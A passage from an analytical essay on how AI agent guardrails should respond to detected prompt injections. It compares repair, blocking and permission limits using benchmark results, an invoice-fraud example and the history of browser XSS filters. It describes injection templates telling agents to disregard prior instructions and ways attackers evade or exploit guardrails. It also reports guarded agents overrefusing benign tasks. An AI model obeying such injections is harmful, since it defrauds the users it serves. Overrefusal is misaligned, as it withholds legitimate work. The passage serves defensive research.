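The most informative comparison is between the untrained model and Tri-Guard, because they use the same framework and differ only in training. Under indirect injection, training raised task success by 46.15 points and attack success by 2.40, or about 19 more finished tasks for each additional successful attack. Under direct injection, the ratio was only about five to one. Whether either trade-off is acceptable depends on how valuable the finished tasks are and how much harm a successful attack does, since one emptied account would outweigh 19 meeting summaries.

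Repair looks even better in comparison with TS-Guard, the guardrail that Mou and colleagues trained for ToolSafe. In TRIAD's framework, a Qwen3-32B agent under indirect injection finished almost no tasks with TS-Guard and 61.59% with Tri-Guard. The attack success rate was less than two percentage points higher with Tri-Guard.

However, much of this difference comes from the agent. TS-Guard does not produce the three verdicts, so Sun and colleagues added a message to its warnings that let the agent either refuse or revise. Qwen3-32B nearly always refused. Given the same kind of warning, GPT-5.1 refused in only 5.49% of cases and completed 52.28% of the tasks, while attacks succeeded in 3.50% of cases. A stronger agent can apparently work out much of the repair itself.

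The results for GPT-5.1 under indirect injection also weaken the claim that repair rescues tasks:

| GPT-5.1, indirect injection | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 27.43% | 70.42% |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 3.50% | 52.28% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 11.37% | 72.75% |

The unguarded agent already completed most of the tasks, so Tri-Guard added little more than two points. It mainly helped by reducing attack success, which TS-Guard reduced further. If newer agents resemble GPT-5.1 more than Qwen3-32B, the case for repair will depend less on the tasks it rescues from attacks and more on the tasks a stricter guardrail would leave unfinished.

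Tri-Guard also loses some legitimate work. AgentHarm, the other benchmark, contains harmful and benign requests but no injections. Unguarded agents refused 0% to 3.98% of the benign requests, while agents under TRIAD with Tri-Guard refused 12.50% to 19.32%. On the 51 ordinary tasks from Agent Security Bench, run without attacks, TRIAD came close to the unguarded agent's performance, so the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the kind of task.

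To weigh refusals against harm, Sun and colleagues combined the agent's score on benign tasks, B, with its score on harmful ones, H, both between 0 and 1:

HS = 2·B·(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

The score is a harmonic mean, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything or by helping with everything. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 62.42 with no guardrail, 73.53 with the untrained model and 80.92 with Tri-Guard. GPT-5.1's score fell slightly, from 80.31 to 79.73.

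### What these scores leave out

In these tests, Sun and colleagues score each attack as either a full success or a failure. They count only calls to the attacker's tools, so the score also leaves out anything the attacker gains through the user's own tools, such as the redirected payment in the invoice case.

Such gains could hardly arise in the published runs, because the agents called the tools with no arguments and the simulated tools replied with a fixed success message. For example, an attacker could not change the amount of a payment, because the payment tool took no amount. The 7.80% therefore does not estimate s, the chance that harm survives a repair, and cannot show that s is below q, as it must be for repair to be safer than a two-verdict guardrail.

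AgentHarm does count partial harm, since its harm score gives credit for each part of a harmful task that the agent completes. When GPT-5.1 under TRIAD failed to refuse a harmful request, it scored 48.01 out of 100 on average, so partial harm was common enough to matter. But in these tests the user is the adversary and the correct verdict is REFUSE, so the appendix doesn't measure partial harm in cases where TRIAD is meant to repair the plan.

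The attacks also suit a repairing guardrail. Both templates in the main experiments tell the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and use only one named attacker tool. One also falsely states that the user's task is complete. An agent that obeys will drop the user's task, which partly explains why the unguarded agents completed so few tasks. The hostile step is also easy to separate from the legitimate ones because it uses a different tool for a different purpose.

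Some agents carried out the attacker's instructions and the user's task in the same run. With Gemini-2.5-Pro and no guardrail, indirect attacks succeeded in 88.72% of cases and the agent completed the user's task in 36.39%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have done both in at least 25% of cases.

Small changes in wording mattered a lot under direct injection. Against TRIAD, the template without the false claim of completion succeeded in 18.92% of cases with Qwen3-32B and 23.77% with GPT-5.1, compared with 4.22% and 11.03% for the template with the claim. The other two agents showed similar gaps, perhaps because the extra claim made the injection easier to recognise. Sun and colleagues tested all five of the benchmark's templates and found attack success between 5.93% and 7.55%, but only for indirect injections against Qwen3-32B, where wording made little difference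 anyway.

TRIAD's published tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker, and results against fixed attacks can be badly misleading. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems that fetch documents into a model's prompt. The defence cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 79% to 1%. An attacker who knew about the defence then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when there was no defence. This attacker reused the released attack text and did no optimisation. TRIAD works differently and might resist adaptive attacks much better, but the published tests don't show whether it does.

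A last reservation, about task success, is that the guarded agent gets a hint that the unguarded agent never receives. The message that accompanies an UPDATE verdict also lists the tools the agent has already used and suggests that it consider others. Since the benchmark's tasks typically need at least two different tools, this hint may help the agent finish them regardless of what the feedback says about the attack.

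### The same detector with two responses

A fairer test would keep the detector fixed and change only what happens after it flags an attack. Mou and colleagues came close to this by putting the same detector, TS-Guard, into two guardrail systems. LlamaFirewall ends the run when it detects an attack, while their own TS-Flow returns TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it continue. However, their LlamaFirewall setup also included an input filter, so the response to an attack wasn't the only difference.

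| Agent and test | Attack success, abort | Attack success, feedback | Task success, abort | Task success, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 0.95% | 1.16% | 20.79% | 42.78% |
| GPT-4o, direct injection | 5.50% | 6.76% | 2.75% | 18.87% |
| GPT-4o, indirect injection | 5.50% | 6.19% | 46.63% | 49.01% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 1.05% | 1.79% | 36.46% | 42.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct injection | 5.75% | 7.25% | 4.00% | 30.00% |
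| Qwen2.5-14B, indirect injection | 6.50% | 7.00% | 50.00% | 58.12% |

Feedback led to more finished tasks in all six comparisons, by 2 to 26 points. Attack success also rose in all six, but by at most 1.5 points. This is probably the best evidence for repair, because little of the difference can come from a better detector.

The small rise in attack success is what one would expect. Suppose the agent's first plan follows the injection with probability u, a revised plan does so with probability v, and the guardrail wrongly approves a hostile plan with probability m. If the guardrail aborts, the attack succeeds with probability u·m. If it allows one revision, the probability is:

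u·m + u·(1 − m)·v·m = u·m·[1 + (1 − m)·v]

When m is small, repair therefore raises the attack success rate by a proportion close to v. If one revised plan in five still follows the injection, the rate rises by about a fifth, for example from 5% to 6%. A survey in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) also warns that when robots and other physical agents replan, they preserve useful work but may still arrive at an unsafe plan after repeated attempts.

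The formula assumes that the guardrail judges the revised plan as accurately as the first one, which is reasonable for a crude injection. But an attacker who aims for partial compliance would try to write the injection so that the agent's second choice still benefits him and looks more innocent. Both v and the chance of a wrong approval would then be higher at the second check than at the first.

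More detailed feedback also helped the agent. When Mou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B only TS-Guard's safety rating, indirect attacks succeeded in 26.04% of cases and the agent completed 52.45% of the tasks. With the full analysis, attacks succeeded in 7.00% of cases and the agent completed 58.12% of the tasks. The analysis could also help an attacker who managed to read it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guardrails that forecast an action's consequences, block the action if the forecast is bad, and send the forecast back so that the agent can revise. They then deliberately spoiled the forecasts. The tests covered limits on tools, resources and information flow in digital workflows, not prompt injection, and were scored from 0 to 100.

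| Qwen3.5-27B as the agent | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Irrelevant content instead | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Forecast inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The agent scored higher on safety with irrelevant or inverted feedback than with genuine feedback, presumably because interruptions alone made it do less. The effect of the feedback's content showed up in how many tasks the agent completed. By the same reasoning, the rise in completed tasks under TRIAD is better evidence that the agent used Tri-Guard's feedback. The fall in attack success is weak evidence, because attack success fell further with the untrained model.

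On average across the agents, the forecasting guardrail that could block actions also used 6.31 times as many tokens on these workflows as running without forecasting.

### When the guardrail doesn't see the problem

Feedback can only help if the guardrail raises an alarm, and many harmful actions look like ordinary progress. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) studied this without an attacker. They took tasks that an agent could already complete on a desktop computer, kept the user's instructions unchanged and planted hazards in the environment. For example, one task asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and they added other entries that it should leave alone.

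The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 45 of these tasks. A guardrail based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview could block an action and explain why, after which the agent had at most two retries. The paired results are small enough to give as counts:

| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after retries | – | 2 |

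The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had previously been safe. The outcomes of the other 42 runs did not change. Detection was the weak point, as the guardrail judged 79.9% of actions correctly across the whole action test but only 50% of those from the tasks with planted hazards.

These hazards, such as acting on the wrong target or changing more than the task required, are more like altered values than like the attacker tools in Agent Security Bench. If guardrails miss accidental hazards of this kind, they should miss the ones an attacker plants at least as often.

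In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured how much plan repair adds to a check that already runs before each tool call. They ran 400 scenarios on four models under each condition. The scenarios covered unsafe tool use in general, such as risky financial transactions and changes to system settings.

| Condition | Unsafe tool calls | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% |
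| Check before each tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Check plus plan repair | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The check with repair was significantly better than no guardrail, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance (p = 0.614). The 1,600 runs with repair included only 31 attempts to revise a plan. None led the agent to a different unsafe tool call, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

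Verma and colleagues had more data on repairing written answers. They took 426 answers that had scored too low on a set of eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability, and tried three ways of improving them. Asking the model again raised 49.1% above the threshold. Having a separate safety-tuned model rewrite the answers using the evaluator's comments raised 96.9% above it, but average usefulness fell by 22.3%. When the original model revised its own answers using the comments, 60.3% passed, with no significant loss of usefulness compared with asking again.

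Of the 169 answers that still failed after self-revision, 21 (12.4%) were worse than before. These made up about 5% of all the answers.

Evidence from coding agents is somewhat more favourable. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared runs with and without learned guardrails and found 129 cases where the guardrails prevented an abnormal action. In 100 of these, the agent still finished all the legitimate work. Across the whole comparison, 55 runs lost some legitimate work, often because the agent gave up on parts of the task it could have done safely.

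### Safe completions

OpenAI has applied the same idea to what a model writes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method the company used in training GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This approach was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material when it was phrased neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the question was phrased more bluntly.

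The new method starts by teaching the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, graders score each response for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1. (This s has nothing to do with the survival rate of an attack.) The reward is their product:

r = h · s

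Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.27. A general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. The model learns to give the general answer. But an answer with a mild violation might score 0.9 and 0.8, for a higher reward of 0.72. The method therefore depends on graders penalising small amounts of dangerous detail heavily enough. Similarly, a guardrail that repairs plans depends on recognising what the attacker can still use.

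Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety rules, judged the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave broadly similar results. Safety improved most clearly on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help.

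The researchers also measured how serious the remaining failures were, which the injection tests did not do. Among unsafe answers to biology questions with weapons potential, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction. Later work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between what a model will and won't answer, and tries only to make the refusals more constructive.

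The parallel with agents is imperfect. With a limited answer, a grader can judge everything the user will receive before anyone reads it. A guardrail that approves a revised tool call checks only one step of an unfinished run, and the agent may still have the attacker's text in its history when it plans the next step.

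## The case for blocking the action or ending the run

The first reason to block is that a repaired plan still relies on whatever the guardrail didn't remove, which may not be trustworthy. In the invoice case, the request for a forwarding rule is good evidence that someone other than the supplier wrote at least part of the email. The new account number came in the same email, so it deserves much less trust than it would on its own.

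Suppose 1 in 100 of the account changes the company hears about is fraudulent. An employee might reasonably accept one after a quick check. But when the same email also asks the company to forward its mail to an outside address, the account change is nearly always fraudulent. A guardrail that deletes the forwarding request and passes on the rest therefore removes the best evidence of fraud, leaving the agent less able to judge the account change than if it had read the original email.

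A guardrail that has found one malicious part also has no proof that it has found them all. Suppose an email contains k malicious parts and the guardrail finds each with probability d, independently of the others. Then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

chance of finding all = dᵏ

If an email contains three injected instructions (k = 3) and a guardrail independently detects each with probability 0.8 (d = 0.8), it has a 99.2% chance of detecting at least one, which is enough to block the whole email. A complete repair requires detecting all three, and the chance of that is 51.2%. In 48% of cases, a repairing guardrail would remove some of the injected instructions but leave others in the email.

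Assuming independence slightly overstates the case for blocking, since parts written in the same style tend to get past a detector together. An attacker who expects a block can also leave out the clumsy parts and send only the new account number. With k = 1, the two probabilities are equal and blocking has no advantage, although the attacker has had to drop the rest of his attack.

The argument is also weaker when a source has many authors. A malicious comment under a product page is poor evidence that the shop's own price is wrong. Suspicion should extend to anything the commenter could have written, but software often has no record of who wrote the comment.

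### From one action to the whole run

"Blocking" covers responses of very different strength:

| Response | In the invoice case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The agent can't create the forwarding rule but carries on | The email, with its other two requests, in the agent's history |
| Discard the source | The software removes the email and the agent carries on without it | Anything the agent has already derived from the email; the bill goes unpaid |
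| End the run | The agent stops and the employee gets a message | The email in the inbox, where tomorrow's run may read it again |

Blocking one action is similar to repair, because the agent usually makes a new plan and continues. Discarding a source works best before the agent has read it, as when Chen and colleagues replaced flagged web pages with a notice. Once the agent has read the source, the software would also have to find every plan, summary and saved note that depends on it. Restarting from an earlier point in the history is simpler, but it doesn't undo the tool calls made since then.

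None of these responses undoes a completed step, and an abrupt stop can cause further damage. For example, an agent stopped after paying a bill but before recording the payment may pay it again in the next run.

### Actions that run during a hold

A block also has to take effect in time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks work. The controls were cancellation, timeouts, and approval gates, which pause a run until a person decides. Khan wrote minimal test programs that contained no language model and whose only side effects were log entries, then checked whether any entries appeared when the run should have been paused or stopped.

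Five of the six frameworks have a gate that acts before a tool runs, and all five gates had the same flaw. A model can issue several tool calls in one step, and if one needs approval, the framework pauses that call while another goes ahead. In the invoice case, the agent might issue the calls for the forwarding rule and the payment together. The employee rejects the forwarding rule, but the payment has already been made.

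The five were LangGraph and its JavaScript port, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, offers review only after the event. Khan also found tools that took effect after being cancelled, actions that completed after a reported timeout and, in LangGraph, completed actions that ran again when the run resumed.

With real models driving unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, including every run in which the model proposed the risky combination of parallel calls. How often models propose that combination depends heavily on the task. In more natural customer service episodes, they made their changes one at a time, so the gap caused no leaks. An injection can still exploit the gap by getting the agent to request the calls together.

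Khan tested approval gates, not guardrails that use a model to judge actions. But a guardrail that takes several seconds to judge one call, as TRIAD does, would leave the same opening if the framework ran other calls in the meantime.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, through which every outside effect must pass. It holds each effect until someone approves or rejects it, cancels the rejected ones, drops duplicates after a restart and blocks effects from cancelled runs. In the tests it stopped every violation, added about one millisecond to each write and still let legitimate customer service tasks finish. Its guarantee covers only effects that pass through it. SoundGate enforces refusals that something else has decided on and doesn't try to recognise injections itself.

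### How Path-Aligned Attribution decides

Liu and colleagues built an auditor for the mildest response, blocking one action. They call it Path-Aligned Attribution, or PAA. It reviews an action just before it would send something out, change something lasting or deliver a result. For the j-th such action, its input is:

Uⱼ = ⟨I, Pⱼ, bⱼ⟩

Here I is the initial context, including the user's task, skills, memory and permissions. Pⱼ is the record of messages, tool calls and results so far, without the agent's private reasoning, and bⱼ is the pending action with all its arguments.

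The refund attack shows why it isn't enough to know where a value came from. The agent took both the amount of the third refund and the reason to pay it from the false digest. Copying an amount from a tool's reply is ordinary work. Treating the reply as grounds for a new payment gives it an authority that the user never granted. PAA separates these uses in three stages:

1. Code registers every visible piece of text as a source and marks whether an attacker could have written to that channel. A model lists what the user's task asks for, with quotations.
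2. A model splits the pending action into elements, such as the operation, the recipient, the amount or a claim in a report. For each element it identifies the source of the value and the source of the decision. Code checks that the quoted passages exist.
3. A model judges whether the task warrants this use of the source, whether the effect is material, and whether the source steers the decision or conflicts with other evidence. Fixed rules turn these judgments into PASS or BLOCK.

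With an exception for missing outputs, PAA blocks only when an attacker could have reached an element's source, the task does not warrant the use of that element, and the effect is material. The source must also either steer the decision without authority or contradict other visible evidence. PAA blocked the third refund on these grounds, because the digest steered the decision to pay and conflicted with other records.

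When Liu and colleagues dropped the rule's other conditions and blocked any action that drew on a source an attacker could reach, the rule blocked between 84% and 100% of harmless actions. Agents have to read mail and files to do their work, so distrusting a whole source is practical only after some evidence of tampering.

### Results on 3,112 decisions

The test set contains 3,112 pending actions from the 479 staged attacks and their clean counterparts. Blocking was the right verdict for 1,140 of them. The closest competitor, ARGUS, passes an action only if trusted sources support it and it stays within limits derived from the task. In the results below, both auditors ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

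| Actions judged | Agent | PAA, harmful blocked | PAA, harmless blocked | ARGUS, harmful blocked | ARGUS, harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| All | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| Tool calls only | Claude Code | 86.9% | 7.0% | 75.4% | 48.1% |
| Tool calls only | Codex | 87.5% | 7.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because ARGUS does not judge final messages, and the first two rows count each of those as a pass. On tool calls alone, ARGUS also catches most of the harmful actions, but it blocks far more of the harmless ones.

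PAA's results depend on the model behind it. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 88.9% of harmful actions and 21.9% of harmless ones on the Claude Code runs. On the Codex runs, it blocked 67.9% of harmful actions and 14.0% of harmless ones.

A 6% false-block rate would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in this test, where more than a third of the actions were harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, an auditor that blocks 86% of harmful actions and 6% of harmless ones would block about 70 harmless actions for every harmful one. A run is more likely to be wrongly blocked than a single action, since it contains several actions. With Sonnet 5, PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the clean runs that contained an outside action or a lasting change, and withheld a finished result in 8% to 14% of all clean runs.

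### When the auditor misses 14%

PAA missed 14% of harmful actions, but a typical attack in the test involved two or three. If misses were independent, an attack that needed two harmful actions would get both past PAA only about 2% of the time. However, some attacks offer only one chance to catch them, and a claim that gets past the auditor once may well do so again. Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded runs to see which action the auditor would have blocked first. With Sonnet 5, it was a harmful action in 87.5% of the attacks on Claude Code and 88.7% of those on Codex, and a harmless one in roughly another 5%. In the remaining 6% to 8%, the auditor would have blocked nothing.

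A block can also come too late to prevent some of the damage. In the Codex runs, the first block was on a harmful action in 89% of attacks, but on the earliest harmful action in only 84%. In about 5% of attacks, at least one harmful action would have gone through before the first block. The replay didn't stop any actions, so it couldn't show what the agent would have done after a block.

PAA did worst on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of harmful actions, depending on the agent and the model. In most of the cases it missed, it classified the effect as too minor to matter. In about a third, it failed to trace the effect to its source, typically because a final message repeated claims from a report the attack had already corrupted.

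Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a false fact will also get through if nothing visible contradicts it. The new account number in the invoice case could be such a fact. If the agent had looked up past payments, the old account number would be in the record and PAA could detect the conflict. But in that example the attacker asked for the payment history, so a guardrail that removed his request as unnecessary might also remove the evidence needed to catch the altered account.

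### Stripping and reassembly

Long before language models, web developers faced a similar choice between repairing hostile input and rejecting it. They learned that deleting a forbidden string can create a new copy of it. For example, a filter that deletes "bad" from "babadd" leaves "ba" and "d", which join to form "bad".

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-developed list of software and hardware flaws. Its entry CWE-182 covers filters that reduce, or "collapse", data into an unsafe value. Its examples include web servers that removed parts of a file path and so created a path to a restricted folder. In another example, a filter removed a script tag that the attacker had nested inside a second one.

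Rerunning the filter until nothing changes would fix the toy example. TRIAD similarly checks a revised plan before the agent acts on it. CWE's advice is to define acceptable input, then reject anything that does not conform or transform it into something that does. This allows repair if the program checks the result against the definition. Such a definition is easy to write for a date or a file name, but nobody can write one for a supplier's email, where deleting one sentence can change the meaning of the next.

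### Browsers that repaired web pages

The closest historical test of the two policies is the browser filter for cross-site scripting (XSS). In an XSS attack, the attacker gets his own script to run inside a page from a site that the victim trusts. In the reflected form, he puts the script in a link, and a vulnerable site copies it from the request into the page it sends back. A browser can look for this by checking whether any script in the page also appears in the request. A match may be an attack.

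Microsoft built a cross-site scripting (XSS) filter into Internet Explorer 8 that repaired pages instead of blocking them. David Ross, its creator, described the design in *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008), a post on the Microsoft Security Response Center blog. The filter had to avoid disrupting legitimate pages, and Ross considered blocking entire pages unacceptable. Instead, the filter replaced a character or so in the suspicious script with a "#", which broke the script and left the rest of the page intact. Ross warned that if the filter replaced quotation marks, an attacker could deliberately trigger it to break a harmless page in a way that made an attack possible.

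The way Internet Explorer 8's XSS filter changed pages allowed XSS attacks on websites that had no such flaw of their own, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2009-4074 Detail*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw*, which covers a talk at the Black Hat conference in Barcelona, lists Google, Wikipedia and Twitter among the sites at risk. The speakers, Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay, also warned that attackers could use the filter to disable a page's own security scripts. By then Microsoft had released fixes in January and March 2010 and was planning another, IT World Canada reported.

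Google's Chrome got its own filter, the XSS Auditor, in 2010. It also repaired pages by default, but it removed the whole suspicious script instead of altering a character. This avoided some of Microsoft's problems but left another. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that an attacker could copy a legitimate script from the victim's page into a request. The browser would find the same script in both places, mistake it for an attack and remove it. The attacker could thus "snipe" a script that protected the page, for example, while everything that relied on it kept running.

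West (2016), in *Intent to Ship*, therefore proposed that Chrome block the whole page by default. "Filtering is in some ways the worst of all possible worlds," he wrote. In one week, a test version of Chrome had filtered scripts 2,617 times and blocked whole pages 16 times. The filtered cases were about 0.0003% of page views, so the change would break few pages. A scan posted in the discussion found that about 93% of the sites that had set a policy for the filter had already chosen blocking. A Google engineer added that the company had suffered XSS attacks specific to Internet Explorer where it had forgotten to turn on blocking. Blocking became the default in Chrome 57.

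Blocking had a different flaw. An attacker could load someone else's page inside his own, put a guess about its contents in the request, and see whether the browser blocked it, which meant the guess was right. Lawrence (2018), in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, describes both this leak and the abuse of page repair, and reports that Microsoft had removed the filter from its Edge browser. A bug that made the filter check the wrong pages prompted the removal, but in its review the team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

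Chrome then went back to repairing pages instead of blocking them. Braun, who had co-written a 2013 paper on the dangers of filtering, dates the change to January 2019 and its general release to April. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* links it to new research on the leaks. The old attack soon returned when a researcher known as terjanq, in a hacking contest, got Chrome to remove a script that a page's security check depended on and then ran his own code. He considered filtering more dangerous than blocking.

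In July 2019, Sepez's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* proposed removing Chrome's filter. He cited widespread bypasses, broken legitimate sites and leaks that had proved hard to fix, and wrote that when an attack is detected, "there's nothing good to do". Chrome's developers disabled the filter in August and removed it for Chrome 78. WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, kept its version until 2021, when Fulgham announced in *Intent to Remove* that the upkeep far outweighed a benefit that was small and "perhaps nonexistent".

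This history modestly favours blocking over repair. Repair let attackers break into sites that were otherwise safe, while blocking let them guess at what a page contained, which is usually less harmful. Both problems arose because an attacker could make the filter react to harmless text at will, and switching from repair to blocking changed only what the attacker gained. A guardrail for agents would have a similar weakness if an attacker could get it to delete a genuine warning, such as a supplier's standing note that it never changes its bank account by email.

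Browser makers could also drop their imperfect detectors because websites can prevent most XSS at the source, by handling text safely and telling the browser which scripts to run. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, agent developers can't rely on a similar fix if they drop theirs.

### Refusals that an attacker provokes

The main objection to blocking is that it gives an attacker an easy way to stop the agent's work. Any injection the guardrail detects is enough, even one the agent would have ignored, and an obvious injection is easier to write than a subtle one.

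Guardrails can refuse nearly everything even when nobody is trying to make them refuse, as TS-Guard did in tests by Sun and colleagues. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker could write text that leads PAA to block harmless actions, but they have not measured how often this would work. In one group of their office tasks on Codex, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the skills it had loaded required it to write one. The test set counted 91 actions affected by this contradiction as harmless because no attack was behind them. PAA blocked 31 of these actions with Sonnet 5 and 86 with GPT-5.5. The blocks were arguably correct, since the user had forbidden new files, but an attacker who could plant a similar contradiction might stop a lot of legitimate work.

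One reply works for weak agents but becomes less convincing as agents improve. An injection already keeps a weak agent such as Qwen3-32B from doing its task, so the user loses almost nothing when the guardrail ends the run. But GPT-5.1 usually finished the task despite the injection, and a guardrail that ended every one of those runs would let the attacker stop tasks he couldn't have stopped before.

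A better reply is to block no more than the evidence requires. If a stranger sends a hostile email and the software discards only that email, the attacker has blocked only his own message. This fails when the attacker can write to something the user needs, such as a shared document or, in the invoice case, the supplier's mailbox. The bill then goes unpaid, but the employee has a reason to phone the supplier, who would then learn about the break-in.

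It also matters that a refusal is visible and usually cheap to put right, while a stolen payment may be neither. Let c be the cost of a blocked task, h the harm if the attack succeeds, s the chance that the harm survives a repair, and p the chance that an alarm is genuine. If a repair always saves the task, blocking is the cheaper response when:

p·s·h > c

Suppose the invoice is for 1,200 euros, s is 0.4, and having someone pay the bill by hand costs the company 20 euros. If the alarm is certainly genuine, the expected loss from a repair is 480 euros, so the company should block. But if 70 alarms in 71 are false, as in the earlier calculation, the expected loss falls to about 7 euros and blocking costs more than it saves. Blocking becomes cheaper than repairing once more than about one alarm in 24 is genuine. An attacker who wants only disruption can set off as many genuine alarms as he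 likes, which raises p and makes the company block more.

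## The case for limiting what the agent is allowed to do

Repair and blocking change how often an attack succeeds, but not h, the harm it does when it succeeds. A company can reduce h by giving its agent fewer tools and tighter limits. If the agent that pays the bills has no access to mailbox settings, it can't carry out the request for a forwarding rule, even if nobody recognises the request as an attack.

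The idea is much older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing systems that protect information. One was least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access needed for the job, to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another was fail-safe defaults, under which a system grants access only where a rule permits it. They argued that a designer's mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, which users soon notice, whereas a mistake in a system built on prohibitions tends to allow access it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use.

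A guardrail that looks for suspicious text and removes it is built on prohibitions, since whatever it fails to recognise stays in. Permissions limit what such a miss can cost. For a guardrail that repairs, the expected harm of one attack was (a + r·s)·h. If permissions cap the loss from any one attack at L, it becomes:

expected harm = (a + r·s) · min(h, L)

The difference between a guardrail that repairs and one that can only allow or block shrinks in the same way, to r·min(h, L)·(q − s). With a low enough cap, the choice between repairing and blocking matters much less. This is a strong argument for limiting permissions, because no good estimates of s and q exist.

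However, a cap only reduces the harm from attacks that aim to exceed it. With L = 20, the expected harm of the overt attack in the earlier example falls from 2.5 to 0.5, but the modest attack stays at 6.8 because it aims for no more than 20. The cap also has to allow legitimate work. An agent that pays 1,200-euro invoices needs permission to pay 1,200 euros, so an attacker can request that amount or many smaller payments.

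### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT in its March 2026 post on prompt injection. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the invoice case, the source is the supplier's email, and the sinks are the tools that pay, send mail and change settings. Input filters work on the source, so they have to detect a lie. OpenAI aims to design the system so that manipulation has a limited effect even when it works.

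The post compares the agent to a human customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived, and some may make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so separate software limits the refunds and flags likely phishing emails. The third refund that Liu and colleagues staged relied on a similar false claim. A $500 limit would have stopped that $3,612.59 payment, but the attacker could still have used the same claim to get $499.

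OpenAI's main example of a guarded sink is Safe Url. Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to an outsider. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that merely loading a web address can leak this information, because the address can contain data and the site's owner can read it in the server's logs.

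Safe Url checks the exact address the agent wants to load against an index of addresses that exist on the public web. A separate crawler builds the index without access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, and the agent may load it automatically. For any other address, the software either warns the user and asks for a decision, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. A list of trusted sites wouldn't solve the problem, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

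Safe Url is therefore a graded response too, and its last option is close to repair. TRIAD's UPDATE depends on a guard model judging whether an action serves the user's goal, while Safe Url only has to look up an address, so a persuasive email has less chance of influencing the result. Its guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address and doesn't make the page's content trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's review, calls the measure a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible.

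### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the agent much more. It prevents text that the agent reads from adding any step to its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which would handle the invoice roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account and pays 1,200 euros into it.
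2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number. The planning model never sees its answer.
3. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the company's policies.

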